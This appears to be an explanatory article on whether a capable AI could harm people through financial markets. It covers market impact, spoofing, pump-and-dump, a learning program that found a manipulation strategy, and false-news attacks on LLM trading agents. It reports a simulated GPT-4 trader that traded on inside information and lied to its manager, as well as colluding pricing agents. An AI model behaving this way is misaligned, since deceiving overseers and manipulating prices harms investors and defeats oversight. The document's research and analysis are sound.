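# Can a capable AI cause harm through financial systems such as stock market manipulation?

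## How could an AI do harm without a body?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that normally takes human thought, such as writing, planning or programming. An AI agent takes actions, such as placing orders or running other programs, as well as answering questions. A capable AI can plan and carry out long computer tasks at least as well as a skilled professional. Banks, stock exchanges and investment funds do most of their business on computers, so an AI agent with the right accounts could do much of what a trader or a bank clerk does. Researchers disagree about how much harm it could do by distorting share prices, helping to start a crash or damaging services that people depend on.

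Much of what people depend on already moves as data, so an AI might do harm even though it has no hands and the owner of its computer can switch it off. A bank deposit is an entry in the bank's database, and a payment is a message that leads one bank to lower an entry and another to raise one. Orders to sell shares reach the exchange as messages. Many commands to pumps, valves and power switches are messages too, and engineers operate some of this equipment over a network. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* also lists food supplies, pharmacists' records and the schedules of planes, trains and cargo ships among the things people now organise this way.

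### The objection and the reply

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a clear early statement of the objection in an October talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), on his site Idle Words. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost wholly paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could learn everything about cats and still fail, because he could not pick the animal up and it would not take his advice. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would start in the same position and would have to talk people into doing what it needed. His other examples support a broader claim, that greater intelligence does not guarantee success even to those who have bodies and weapons. Einstein was strong, but he would have to use force on an unwilling cat, and his physics would not help him. Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. The argument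 was still circulating in June, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the story of Hawking's cat.

Some sceptics go further and hold that nothing can be intelligent without a body, a childhood and a culture. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) sets out this view and disputes it. The disagreement hardly matters for markets, because a sell order moves the price by the same amount whether or not the program that sent it is intelligent.

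Hawking himself disagreed. In 2014, he and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of AI systems "outsmarting financial markets", as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from AI, uses the same phrase in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It argues that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection", and could pay or manipulate people to do physical work for it. Neither warning explains how an AI would outsmart markets or what would stop it.

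Holden Karnofsky developed this reply further in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed a system with roughly human skill that could do anything a person can do from a computer at home. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate its makers could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Some copies might have the skills of quantitative traders, who trade by mathematical rules, and could earn money to rent more machines. Others could recruit human allies. Karnofsky compared the copies to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone, and thought that anyone who would worry about those people should worry about the AIs. He accepted that unplugging servers would make things harder for the AIs, but expected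 them to find servers out of reach, such as ones an ally had rented. He stated openly that his argument assumes the copies coordinate against humanity, which is a large assumption. He also found it hard to say how quickly they could make money in markets.

More modest examples may be more useful. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a companion page to a book on AI risk, points to crime bosses who ran their businesses from prison, and to a language model whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist, though nobody had directed the model to gather a crowd. *Superintelligence FAQ*, from 2016, cites the inventor of Bitcoin, who published a design on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire on paper. The Bitcoin example is weaker than it looks, because it is one success among an unknown number of forum posts,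 and the fortune grew only because other people chose, over years, to buy the currency.

The cat analogy fails for a broker's computer, which needs no persuading and carries out any order that arrives with valid credentials and passes its checks. Cegłowski was still right that an AI without a body depends on others, because it can act only through people or machines that accept its messages, and either may refuse them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a similar middle position, treating a body as one channel of influence among several. They also point out that experiments in which language models call software tools do not prove that the models could run critical infrastructure reliably. According to *Embodied AI* (2025), virtual systems can cause harm but, unlike robots, cannot do so directly in the physical world. A trading program can ruin a pension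 fund in an afternoon, but injuring anyone would take further steps, each of which is uncertain.

### Three routes to harm

A person could misuse an AI to commit fraud, for example by having an agent spread a false report about a company or place deceptive orders for its shares. The AI does what its user wants, with speed and skill the user may lack. Misuse also includes cyberattacks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack entirely digitally and with no human involvement, but that the harm depends on the target.

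An AI may also pursue a goal that its owners did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may set a goal that only approximates what they want, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In an experiment that illustrates the second, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A trading agent could go wrong in the first way. The fund that uses it wants profit within the law, but if its instructions mention only profit, the agent may break the law to make more. *Catastrophic AI scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played a stock trader under pressure to earn more. The model traded on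 inside information and then lied about it to its simulated manager. No real money was involved, and one demonstration with an old model cannot establish how often current models would do the same. But it does show that an AI can do this kind of harm without hating people or planning to act against humanity.

Finally, many AIs together may produce a result that none of them intended. Suppose that fifty funds each run an agent that sells a share once its price has fallen by 5%. Each rule is prudent on its own, but if the price falls by 5%, all fifty agents sell at once and drive it down much further. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors which are tolerable in a single system can compound in a network, and they list feedback loops and correlated failures among the causes. They also report that groups of advanced agents already trade million-dollar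 assets. Using the same underlying model may increase the risk. An Anthropic study, summarised in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), found that agents which share a model tend to make similar choices, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. In the same study, agents that set prices colluded.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the subject differently, into malicious use, rogue AIs, competition between developers or nations, and accidents inside organisations. The last two mostly explain why people release an unsafe system or neglect its safeguards. The harm itself still comes from misuse, a wrong goal or interaction, and sometimes from more than one of these, as when a fraudster plants a false story and a hundred trading agents all react to it in the same way.

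### What any such harm needs

To do harm by any route, an AI must have access to an important system, its actions there must have an effect, the safeguards must fail, and the damage must outlast attempts to repair it.

An AI agent with a brokerage account has limited access to the financial system. It can send orders to a broker but cannot, for example, alter the exchange's records. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between the channels through which a system can act, its permissions (such as the authority to start a financial transaction), and the importance of what it can affect. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system may have more technical access than its operators have authorised, and that a system with no tools still has influence if people act on what it writes.

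An order then has to be big enough, or well enough timed, to move a price, and many will not be. The broker may reject an order above a set size, the exchange may halt trading, and a regulator may notice the pattern afterwards and take the profits away. If all of these fail, some of the damage can still be repaired. Exchanges can cancel some trades, banks can restore lost records from copies, and a price that fell for no good reason tends to recover. Anyone who had to sell at the bottom is still left with a loss. Switching off the agent at that stage prevents further orders but does not reverse earlier ones.

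Evidence that one of these conditions is met is not evidence that the others are. Sienicki and Sienicki stress this for catastrophic scenarios, and it applies equally to small ones. For example, an experiment in which an agent logs in to a brokerage account and buys shares shows that the agent has access, but not whether the purchase would move the price.

### Three levels of harm

People who argue about AI risk often have harms of very different sizes in mind. A contained loss falls on some parties while everyone else carries on, as when a fund sells at a false price and its investors lose money. In a systemic crisis, services that a whole economy needs, such as payments or bank lending, stop working. In a May 2026 article reproduced by DebateUS, Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar of the International Monetary Fund described how a cyberattack could cause a systemic crisis.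 Many institutions rely on the same few software platforms, cloud providers and AI models, so one weakness can expose all of them. If several institutions fail together, customers may lose confidence, payments may stall, and firms short of cash may have to sell assets for whatever they can get.

A sharp fall in share prices is far from a catastrophe, which means mass death or lasting collapse. Even a collapse of the financial system would leave people, farms, factories and knowledge in place. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described how his team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. The team did not treat finance as a comparable threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive.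 The team concluded that an AI would need the aim of extinction, control of key physical systems, human help together with concealment, and the ability to keep operating after human support had gone. A catastrophe short of extinction would require less, but the harm would still have to spread from accounts and prices to something physical, such as food, medicine, electricity or weapons.

### How an order changes a price

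A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match, which traders call the order book. Suppose that the book for one small company looks like this:

| Offer | Price per share | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.50 | 400 |
| Sell | $100.10 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.90 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.50 | 300 |
| Buy | $98.00 | 500 |
| Buy | $95.00 | 1,000 |

No trade happens yet, because the highest offer to buy is $99.90 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.10. Then someone sends an order to sell 1,200 shares at whatever price buyers are offering. The exchange matches it with the highest offers first, so the seller gets $99.90 for 200 shares, $99.50 for the next 300, $98.00 for 500 more and $95.00 for the last 200. The best remaining offer to buy is now $95.00, about 5% lower than before, although nothing about the company has changed.

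Traders use the term market impact for the price change that a trade causes. Here it reduced the seller's average price to $98.19 a share, while a seller of 100 shares would have received $99.90. The size of the impact depends on liquidity, which is how much of an asset people can trade quickly without moving its price far. For a very large company, there may be offers to buy thousands of shares at every cent, so the same order would have little effect on the price. The price change may also be temporary. If other traders still think the company is worth $100 a share, they will send new offers to buy and the price will climb back.

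A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back at a lower price before returning them to the lender. In the example, the cheapest shares for sale still cost $100.10 after the drop, so a short seller would gain only if other owners became frightened and offered their shares for less.

Leverage means investing with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. A trader who buys shares with $10,000 of savings and $90,000 of loans loses half the savings when the price falls by 5%. If the lender then sells the shares to recover the loan, that sale uses up still more of the buy orders in the order book.

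Clearing is the step between agreeing to a trade and completing it. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, guarantees that each trade goes through, and takes a deposit from both sides in case one cannot pay. If a firm defaults and its deposit doesn't cover the loss, the clearing house can draw on a fund that its other members have paid into.

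## How can trading alone distort a price?

The seller of 1,200 shares in the order book above pushed the price down by about 5% and lost money by doing so. Most traders try to keep this effect, called market impact, small because it costs them money, but a manipulator causes it on purpose and needs a way to make back more than it costs. Trade-based manipulation distorts the price through orders and trades alone, without false news, so a program could attempt it with just a brokerage account.

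### Spoofing and pump-and-dump

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand. Suppose a trader owns 200 shares of the same small company, and the highest offer to buy is $99.90. She offers her shares at $100.00 and also places orders to buy 5,000 shares at $99.50. Demand now looks heavy, so other traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy, and one of them buys her 200 shares at $100.00. She then cancels the orders for 5,000. She has made $20 more than she would have by selling immediately, so spoofing is worth doing only if she can repeat it many times, which is easy for a program.

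Spoofing works only on people or programs that react to the order book. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulated market with 1,010 ordinary traders, of whom only ten used the order book to predict prices. Over 1,160 simulated trading days with various settings, spoofing was profitable and harmed those ten. Larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

The spoofer also risks having somebody accept the false order. In the example, a large seller could leave her with 5,000 unwanted shares bought at $99.50 when the next offers to buy are at $98.00 and $95.00. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), spoofing is profitable only if the expected gain on the genuine order exceeds the expected loss on the false one. A false order further from the current price is safer, but it probably influences other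 traders less.

In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys a share, drives the price up, and sells to the people who join in. False stories often help, but heavy buying can attract followers without them. Aggarwal and Wu describe manipulators who trade among investors looking for information about a share's true value. These investors see heavy buying but cannot tell whether the buyer knows something. If nobody follows, the manipulator has to sell to the few buyers who were there before, which pushes the price back down and usually loses the manipulator money.

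Both practices are illegal because they take money from other people by deceiving them. Indian rules, for example, prohibit trades that create a false or misleading appearance of trading, according to a legal note on Mondaq. In the United States, the firm Tower Research Capital paid $67 million in 2019 over spoofing in futures markets (Kansal, 2025, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*). Placing a large order and then cancelling it is legal unless the purpose is to deceive other traders.

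### When a round trip makes money

Economists also use a definition that ignores purpose. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) define a round trip as a series of trades in which the trader starts and ends with no holdings, and a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit after costs. Any single attempt may lose money, since prices also move for other reasons. The trader needs a good knowledge of how trades move the stock's price, but no inside information or opinion about the company.

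In one example, the price starts at $10. In the first two periods, each share the trader buys raises the price by $1, and in the third, trades do not move the price. The trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12 and makes $1. She profits because liquidity improved between her purchases and her sale.

Manipulation can be possible even when liquidity doesn't change. Huberman and Stanzl proved that if trades move the price permanently, and in the same way in every period, only linear impact rules manipulation out, meaning that twice as many shares must move the price twice as far. If impact is concave, each extra share in an order moves the price less than the one before. A trader can then buy shares in many small orders and sell them in a few large ones, which lowers the price by less than the buying raised it.

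Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, put numbers on this. In their model, a trader has 21 steps and at each one trades an amount v, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale:

new price = old price + f(v) + random noise

price the trader pays or receives = old price + κv

The function f(v) is the permanent impact, which is θ × v^δ for a purchase and the negative of that for a sale of the same size. The term κv is a temporary cost that makes large purchases more expensive and large sales bring in less. The model uses θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1. If δ were 1, the permanent impact would be linear, but at 0.1, doubling an order increases its permanent impact by only 7%.

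The noise averages out, so the expected profit of a round trip comes to

expected profit = Σ f(v) × h − κ × Σ v²

where h is the trader's holdings just after each trade and Σ means adding up over all the steps. The first sum is what her holdings gain or lose as her own trades move the price, and the second is the temporary cost.

Suppose she makes 14 equal purchases and then 7 equal sales. The most profitable size is 0.2256 units for each purchase, so each sale must be 0.4512 units. The table shows the expected result of these trades, in ten-thousandths of the price unit, and the expected result if impact were linear with the same θ.

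| | Concave impact (δ = 0.1) | Linear impact (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Price after 14 purchases, above start | 12.06 | 3.16 |
| Average price paid, above start | 6.28 | 2.14 |
| Average price received, above start | 7.94 | 0.45 |
| Price after seven sales, above start | 5.60 | 0 |
| Profit on 3.16 units | +5.25 | −5.34 |

With concave impact, she gains about 0.0005. Each sale is twice as large as each purchase but moves the price only slightly further, and she makes half as many sales, so they reverse just over half of the price rise. With linear impact, the sales reverse the whole rise, and she loses about as much as she gains with concave impact. No round trip could make money in the linear case, because the expected profit simplifies to (θ/2 − κ) × Σ v², and κ is larger than θ/2.

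A more uneven split earns more. By the same formula, 18 small purchases followed by three large sales gain about 0.00104, which is the most any strategy can earn here if it buys at one speed and then sells at another.

There are good reasons to doubt that real markets offer this profit. An exponent of 0.1 makes the impact extremely concave. Researchers measure exponents close to 0.5 for large orders, and at 0.5, with the other parameters unchanged, the best such strategy gains only about 0.00006. The model also makes all of f(v) permanent, whereas Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, note that the impact of large orders decays, on average, once the trading stops. This decay can remove the opportunity altogether. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) models a market with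 concave impact where no round trip has a positive expected profit, at least when costs are measured in logarithms of the price, because other traders always trade against the distortion. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' model, nobody notices the pattern, and the price follows the same formula however often the trader exploits it.

### A program that learned the strategy

Tsaknaki and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a program could find such a strategy without being given the equations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Their program received only its holdings, the current step and the price, and it trained for 500 rounds. For comparison, they gave a conventional method the correct form of the equations but not the values of θ, κ and δ. This method estimated those values from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then calculated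 the best strategy. They tested every strategy on 1,000 new round trips, and repeated the procedure 100 times for the conventional method because its estimates varied widely.

| Volatility per step | Learning program, 500 rounds | Conventional method, 500 orders | Conventional method, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | +0.0005 | −0.1071 | +0.0013 |
| 0.0030 | +0.0005 | −0.2562 | +0.0001 |
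| 0.0168 | +0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

At the two lower volatilities, the learning program made a small profit that was unlikely to be luck. At the highest volatility, its average profit was too small to distinguish from zero. The program beat the conventional method whenever both had the same amount of data. Even with ten times as much data as the program, the conventional method did better only at the lowest volatility.

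The conventional method performed poorly because noise made its estimates inaccurate. At the highest volatility, its average estimate of the exponent from 500 orders was 0.99, when the true value was 0.1. A strategy optimized for inaccurate estimates can lose heavily in the actual market.

High volatility does not change the expected profit, but it makes actual profits unreliable even for a trader who knows the equations. The best strategy with two speeds gains about 0.001 per round trip on average, but at the highest volatility its results had a standard deviation of 0.144. The trader would need roughly 77,000 round trips before the average profit was two standard errors above zero. A learning program has the same problem during practice, because one lucky round with a bad strategy earns far more than a typical round with a good one.

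The program settled on buying in each of the first 20 steps and selling everything in the last. By the formula above, the best strategy of this form gains about 0.0005, which is close to what the program earned at the lower volatilities. But the reward formula probably steered the program towards this strategy more than the word "discover" suggests. As printed, it counts the value of each purchase as a gain, so it favours buying early regardless of the effect on the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the reward formula explains the direction of the trades, and that changing a sign in it makes the program sell first. The experiment shows that a simple learner can arrive at a profitable manipulation in a market built to allow one, but it is weaker evidence that the learner worked out why the strategy is profitable.

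A person who wanted to manipulate a market could choose the reward for that purpose. Michael Wellman, a professor at the University of Michigan, said in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* that manipulation was already very common and that he expected manipulators to use the latest tools.

### How much money it takes

To estimate how much trading it takes to move a real price, researchers use the square-root law of market impact:

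price move ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, daily volume is how much of the asset people trade in a day, and Y is a number not far from 1. The law describes large orders that traders split into many small pieces. The evidence for it is unusually strong for a rule about markets. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined every account that traded the liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias, and Y averaged 0.84. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root also fitted data on Apple's shares much better than a straight line. He estimated Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after allowing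 for the likelihood that he had counted several traders' orders as one.

If Y is 1 and a company's shares typically move by 1% a day, an order for 10% of the daily volume moves the price by about 0.3%. If people trade $5 billion of the shares each day, that order costs $500 million. Setting Y to 1 if anything makes manipulation look easier than it is.

The manipulator still holds the shares she bought, so she has not lost the $500 million. While buying, she overpays by an average of about two-thirds of the final price impact, or roughly $1 million in total. If the price falls back before she sells, selling costs her roughly another $1 million. She would have spent about $2 million to briefly move one share price by a third of an ordinary day's change.

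Larger moves quickly become unaffordable, because moving the price twice as far takes four times as many shares. A 5% move would take 25 days' volume, or $125 billion. With the Tokyo average for Y, the same move would take 35 days' volume. These figures are only rough, because the evidence for the law comes from much smaller orders. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) puts the usual range at up to about a tenth of the daily volume.

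Within limits, trading an order faster or slower makes little difference to how far it moves the price. Bouchaud and colleagues give the example of two equal orders, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it lasts and the other 1%. The first takes ten times as long, but both have essentially the same impact. A capable AI might split and time its orders better than a person, but it would still need the money to place them.

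### Where a push is cheap

The same formula makes small companies look vulnerable. Suppose people trade only $200,000 of a company's shares a day and the price typically moves 5%. An order for $20,000 would then move it about 1.6%. To get the same move in the large company's shares, a manipulator would need $12.5 billion. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused two related firms of distorting prices to profit from options. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), the firms targeted relatively small and less liquid shares.

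Large markets also take less money to move when they are under stress. According to *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), the square-root law holds only if the trader splits a large order and others refill the order book between the pieces. If others stop refilling it, as many did in the Flash Crash of May 2010, each sale uses up more of the remaining offers to buy, and the price can fall much further than the law predicts.

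A manipulator can also profit from pushing a price slightly by betting on the move in another market. SEBI alleges that the trading firm Jane Street did this with Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. An option on the index is a contract whose value depends on the index's level. SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* points out that on the day these options expire, people trade far more in them than in the shares.

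The order's main example is 17 January 2024. That morning, Jane Street allegedly bought bank shares and related futures worth 4,370 crore rupees (about $500 million) and raised the index. Meanwhile, it built a position in options that would gain if the index fell, worth 32,115 crore rupees by SEBI's measure. Later it sold heavily and pushed the index down. The Siasat Daily reports a loss of 61.6 crore rupees (about $7 million) on the shares and futures and a profit of 735 crore rupees (about $84 million) on the options. Jane Street denied manipulation before an Indian tribunal in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The next day, SEBI told the tribunal that the firm should explain its trading instead of asking for more documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi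 tells SAT in hearing* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the firm pushed share prices up only modestly. Legal 500 puts its net purchases of shares that morning at about 1,852 crore rupees, and Moneylife puts the day's turnover in the index's 12 shares at 29,225 crore rupees. The purchases were about 6% of turnover, which by the square-root law would move the shares by about a quarter of a typical day's change. The futures would have added to that. The round trip in shares and futures lost money, so it would not count as manipulation on its own by Huberman and Stanzl's definition. The loss was worth taking because the options position was about seven times as large as the purchases. An AI agent could send the same orders, but only if somebody had given it access to hundreds of millions of dollars and to both the stock and derivatives markets.

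Volatility makes a price cheaper to push, but an experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues showed that it also makes the manipulator's profit less certain. A manipulator who trades for money has to weigh the lower cost against that risk, while one who wants to cause damage and can afford the loss would choose the most volatile day.

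## How far can false information move a market?

Information-based manipulation means moving a price by spreading false or misleading news. Someone who spreads a false report can get other people to do the buying or selling that moves the price, rather than paying for the shares herself.

Suppose shares in a fund that tracks the American stock market trade at $100. At 10:00, a manipulator sells 10,000 of them short, and a minute later she posts a false report of an explosion at a government building. Programs that scan the news for alarming words sell within a fraction of a second. People who see the report, or only the falling price, sell after them. Some traders withdraw their offers to buy until they know more, so each sale pushes the price down further. At 10:04 the price reaches $99 and she buys her shares back. At 10:05 the police deny the report, and by 10:10 the price is $100 again.

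The correction restores the price but does not reverse the trades. She has made $10,000, and an investor who sold at $99 and bought again at $100 has lost $1 a share. Investors who took no action have lost nothing, unless they had a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level.

### Three false reports

The table shows the three best-documented cases. The price moves are for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. They come from Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013), Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) and Fortune (2025).

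| False report | Move in the index | How long it lasted | Who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 23 April 2013 | Down 0.93% | About six minutes | The Associated Press |
| Pentagon explosion, 22 May 2023 | Down about 0.3% | Minutes | The Pentagon's police and the local fire department |
| Pause in tariffs, 7 April 2025 | Up more than 7%, then nearly all the way back | Ten minutes or somewhat more | The White House |

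In 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell, briefly losing $136.5 billion in value. If the index typically moved 1% a day, the square-root law implies that a trader would have had to sell about 86% of a day's volume to cause the same fall, far more than the orders on which researchers have tested the law.

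*Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, a blog post based on a trader's price charts, puts the false tweet at 1:07 p.m. and the start of the selling at 1:09. Prices were back at their old level by 1:13. The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12, at about the same time as the recovery. The index was up 1.04% by the end of the day, according to IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*.

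Many people blamed programs that read the news. Gandel (2013) recalled in *Tweet Retreat* that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted almost a year earlier that hackers could cause a crash by planting a false story on a major news site and having Twitter bots repeat it. But if the blog's charts are right, the two-minute delay is hard to explain by programs alone, since they would have reacted almost at once. People may have started the selling, and programs may have sped it up.

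The Pentagon image, which showed a plume of smoke supposedly near the building, was possibly the first AI-generated picture to move the market, according to Bloomberg Law. Nobody knows who made it or why. AFP, in a report carried by The New Arab, traced the earliest tweet to an account that promoted conspiracy theories, but could not find the original source. Snopes says only that the picture "may have" caused the 0.3% dip, which is sensible, because an index often moves that much for no obvious reason. DW valued the fall at around $500 billion, which must be too high, because the index was worth roughly $35 trillion at the time and 0.3% of that is about $100 billion.

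The false 2025 report moved prices much further, and there is no sign that it involved AI or that anyone planned it. Share prices had been falling because of President Trump's new tariffs when his adviser Kevin Hassett gave a television interview. Euronews (2025) found that about two hours later, an account with some 800 followers falsely claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The claim was then repeated by Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. According to GBH (2025), share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m.

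Journalists helped spread the claim, partly because prices were already moving. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that an anchor on the business channel CNBC read it out at about 10:15, that the channel was showing it in an on-screen banner by 10:18, and that Reuters published it at 10:20, citing CNBC. A CNBC spokeswoman said staff had been "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". The rumour had pushed prices up, which made it look more credible. CNBC corrected its report on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story.

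The size of the jump probably depended more on the subject than on the quality of the deception. Investors were nervous, and a real pause would have been worth a great deal to the companies in the index.

### Rumours made with AI

In 2026, courts and regulators dealt with several people who had used AI to invent or spread market news, but none of that news moved prices nearly as much.

The clearest deliberate attempt was in Britain. Christopher Woolcott owned shares worth nearly £70,000 in Touchstone Exploration, an oil company listed in London, and hoped to double their value by staging a £154 million takeover bid. He forged documents and invented identities with guidance from ChatGPT, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). In November he received a two-year suspended prison sentence, according to *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover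 bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026), a statement by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the FCA's earlier statement, *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*, he would have profited if the bid "had been announced" to the market, which implies that it never was. Even with ChatGPT's help on the paperwork, he still needed someone to publish the news.

*两部门联合公布4起编造传播资本市场虚假信息典型案例* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports two cases that Chinese authorities described in November. In March, a group deliberately used AI to write false reports that the securities regulator was suspending new share listings, and posted them from more than 20 accounts. In February, a man had posted an AI-generated claim that the tax on online games and similar services would rise from 6% to 32%. He apparently didn't check it, so he may have just been careless. The authorities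 said that tax rumours had noticeably disturbed the shares of the industries concerned, but gave no figures.

Criminals who can imitate an executive's voice may prefer to ask for money directly, because this kind of fraud doesn't depend on how other traders react. In November, American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI-generated voices and videos of executives and lawyers to persuade companies to make payments, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M* (2026).

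AI mostly makes false reports easier to produce. One person can write hundreds of versions of a rumour, add convincing pictures or voices, and aim each version at the owners of a particular share. An AI agent could also follow many small companies and publish false reports when trading is thin or when nobody is at work to issue a denial. But a report's realism seems to matter less than its source. The 2013 tweet was plain text, yet it moved the index about three times as far as the Pentagon picture did. IBTimes UK attributed the shock to the tweet's source, the Associated Press.

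AI also does not prevent a trusted source from correcting the story. The three large moves ended quickly because each claim was easy to check and somebody with authority denied it. A rumour that a small company is hiding debts would be harder to disprove quickly, and fewer journalists would try. Manipulators therefore have good reason to choose small companies, whose share prices also take less money to move.

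### Programs that trade on the news

Some brokers now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and these agents may read false news without anyone checking it first. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily a short false post can change what such an agent does. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old OpenAI model, and received real market data for 15 American shares along with a selection of news. They counted an attack as successful if adding a false item changed the agent's order. When they repeated the test 150 times without false news, the order never changed.

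False information changed the agent's order in 62% of runs. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions, a more familiar kind of attack, worked in only 14%. Two false reports of about 30 words succeeded every time for all 15 shares. One said that the chief executive had been arrested and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The agent was reacting to signs of credibility that anyone can type. When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or the word "BREAKING" from a successful report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same.

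False good news generally worked better than false bad news. A false report of high earnings changed the order in 71% of runs, and one of low earnings in only 22%, partly because the agent usually owned no shares to sell. Using a larger model did not reliably protect the agent. GPT-4o was still misled by 93% of the invented facts, and GPT-5 did no better. The false information still succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated the decision, but only 9% of the time when the other agents reported to a single trader agent that decided. Models newer than those tested may do better.

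Other experiments found smaller effects. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) generated false financial news and refined it based on how the trading agent reacted. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), 69% of the false items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In another test described in that survey, attackers altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, which reduced the trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 in the worst case. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated false news made one agent lose most of its advantage over the market, while a second agent that followed a more rigid procedure had stable returns.

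All of these experiments were simulations that measured the agents' decisions or returns, not the effect on real prices. Wang and Saxena's agent typically committed about $16,000 after a successful attack. In the earlier example, the large company has $5 billion of daily trading and the small company has $200,000. By the square-root law, about 28,000 agents, each buying that amount, would have to buy together to move the large company's share price by 0.3%, while two could move the small company's by 2%.

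### Profiting from real harm

A false report loses its effect once people know it is false. If the damage to a company is real, its share price may stay low, and a trader who knows about the damage in advance has more time to profit. She might learn of a weakness in the company's products, bet against its shares and then publish what she knows. A criminal might instead cause the damage himself by breaking into the company's computers.

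In 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters learned from a security company, MedSec, of an alleged flaw in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short before publishing the claim, and the price fell about 8%. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) argues that such trading is probably legal in the United States if the flaw is real and nobody breaks a duty of confidence. Market manipulation requires false information, and the law on computer fraud is largely untested in such cases.

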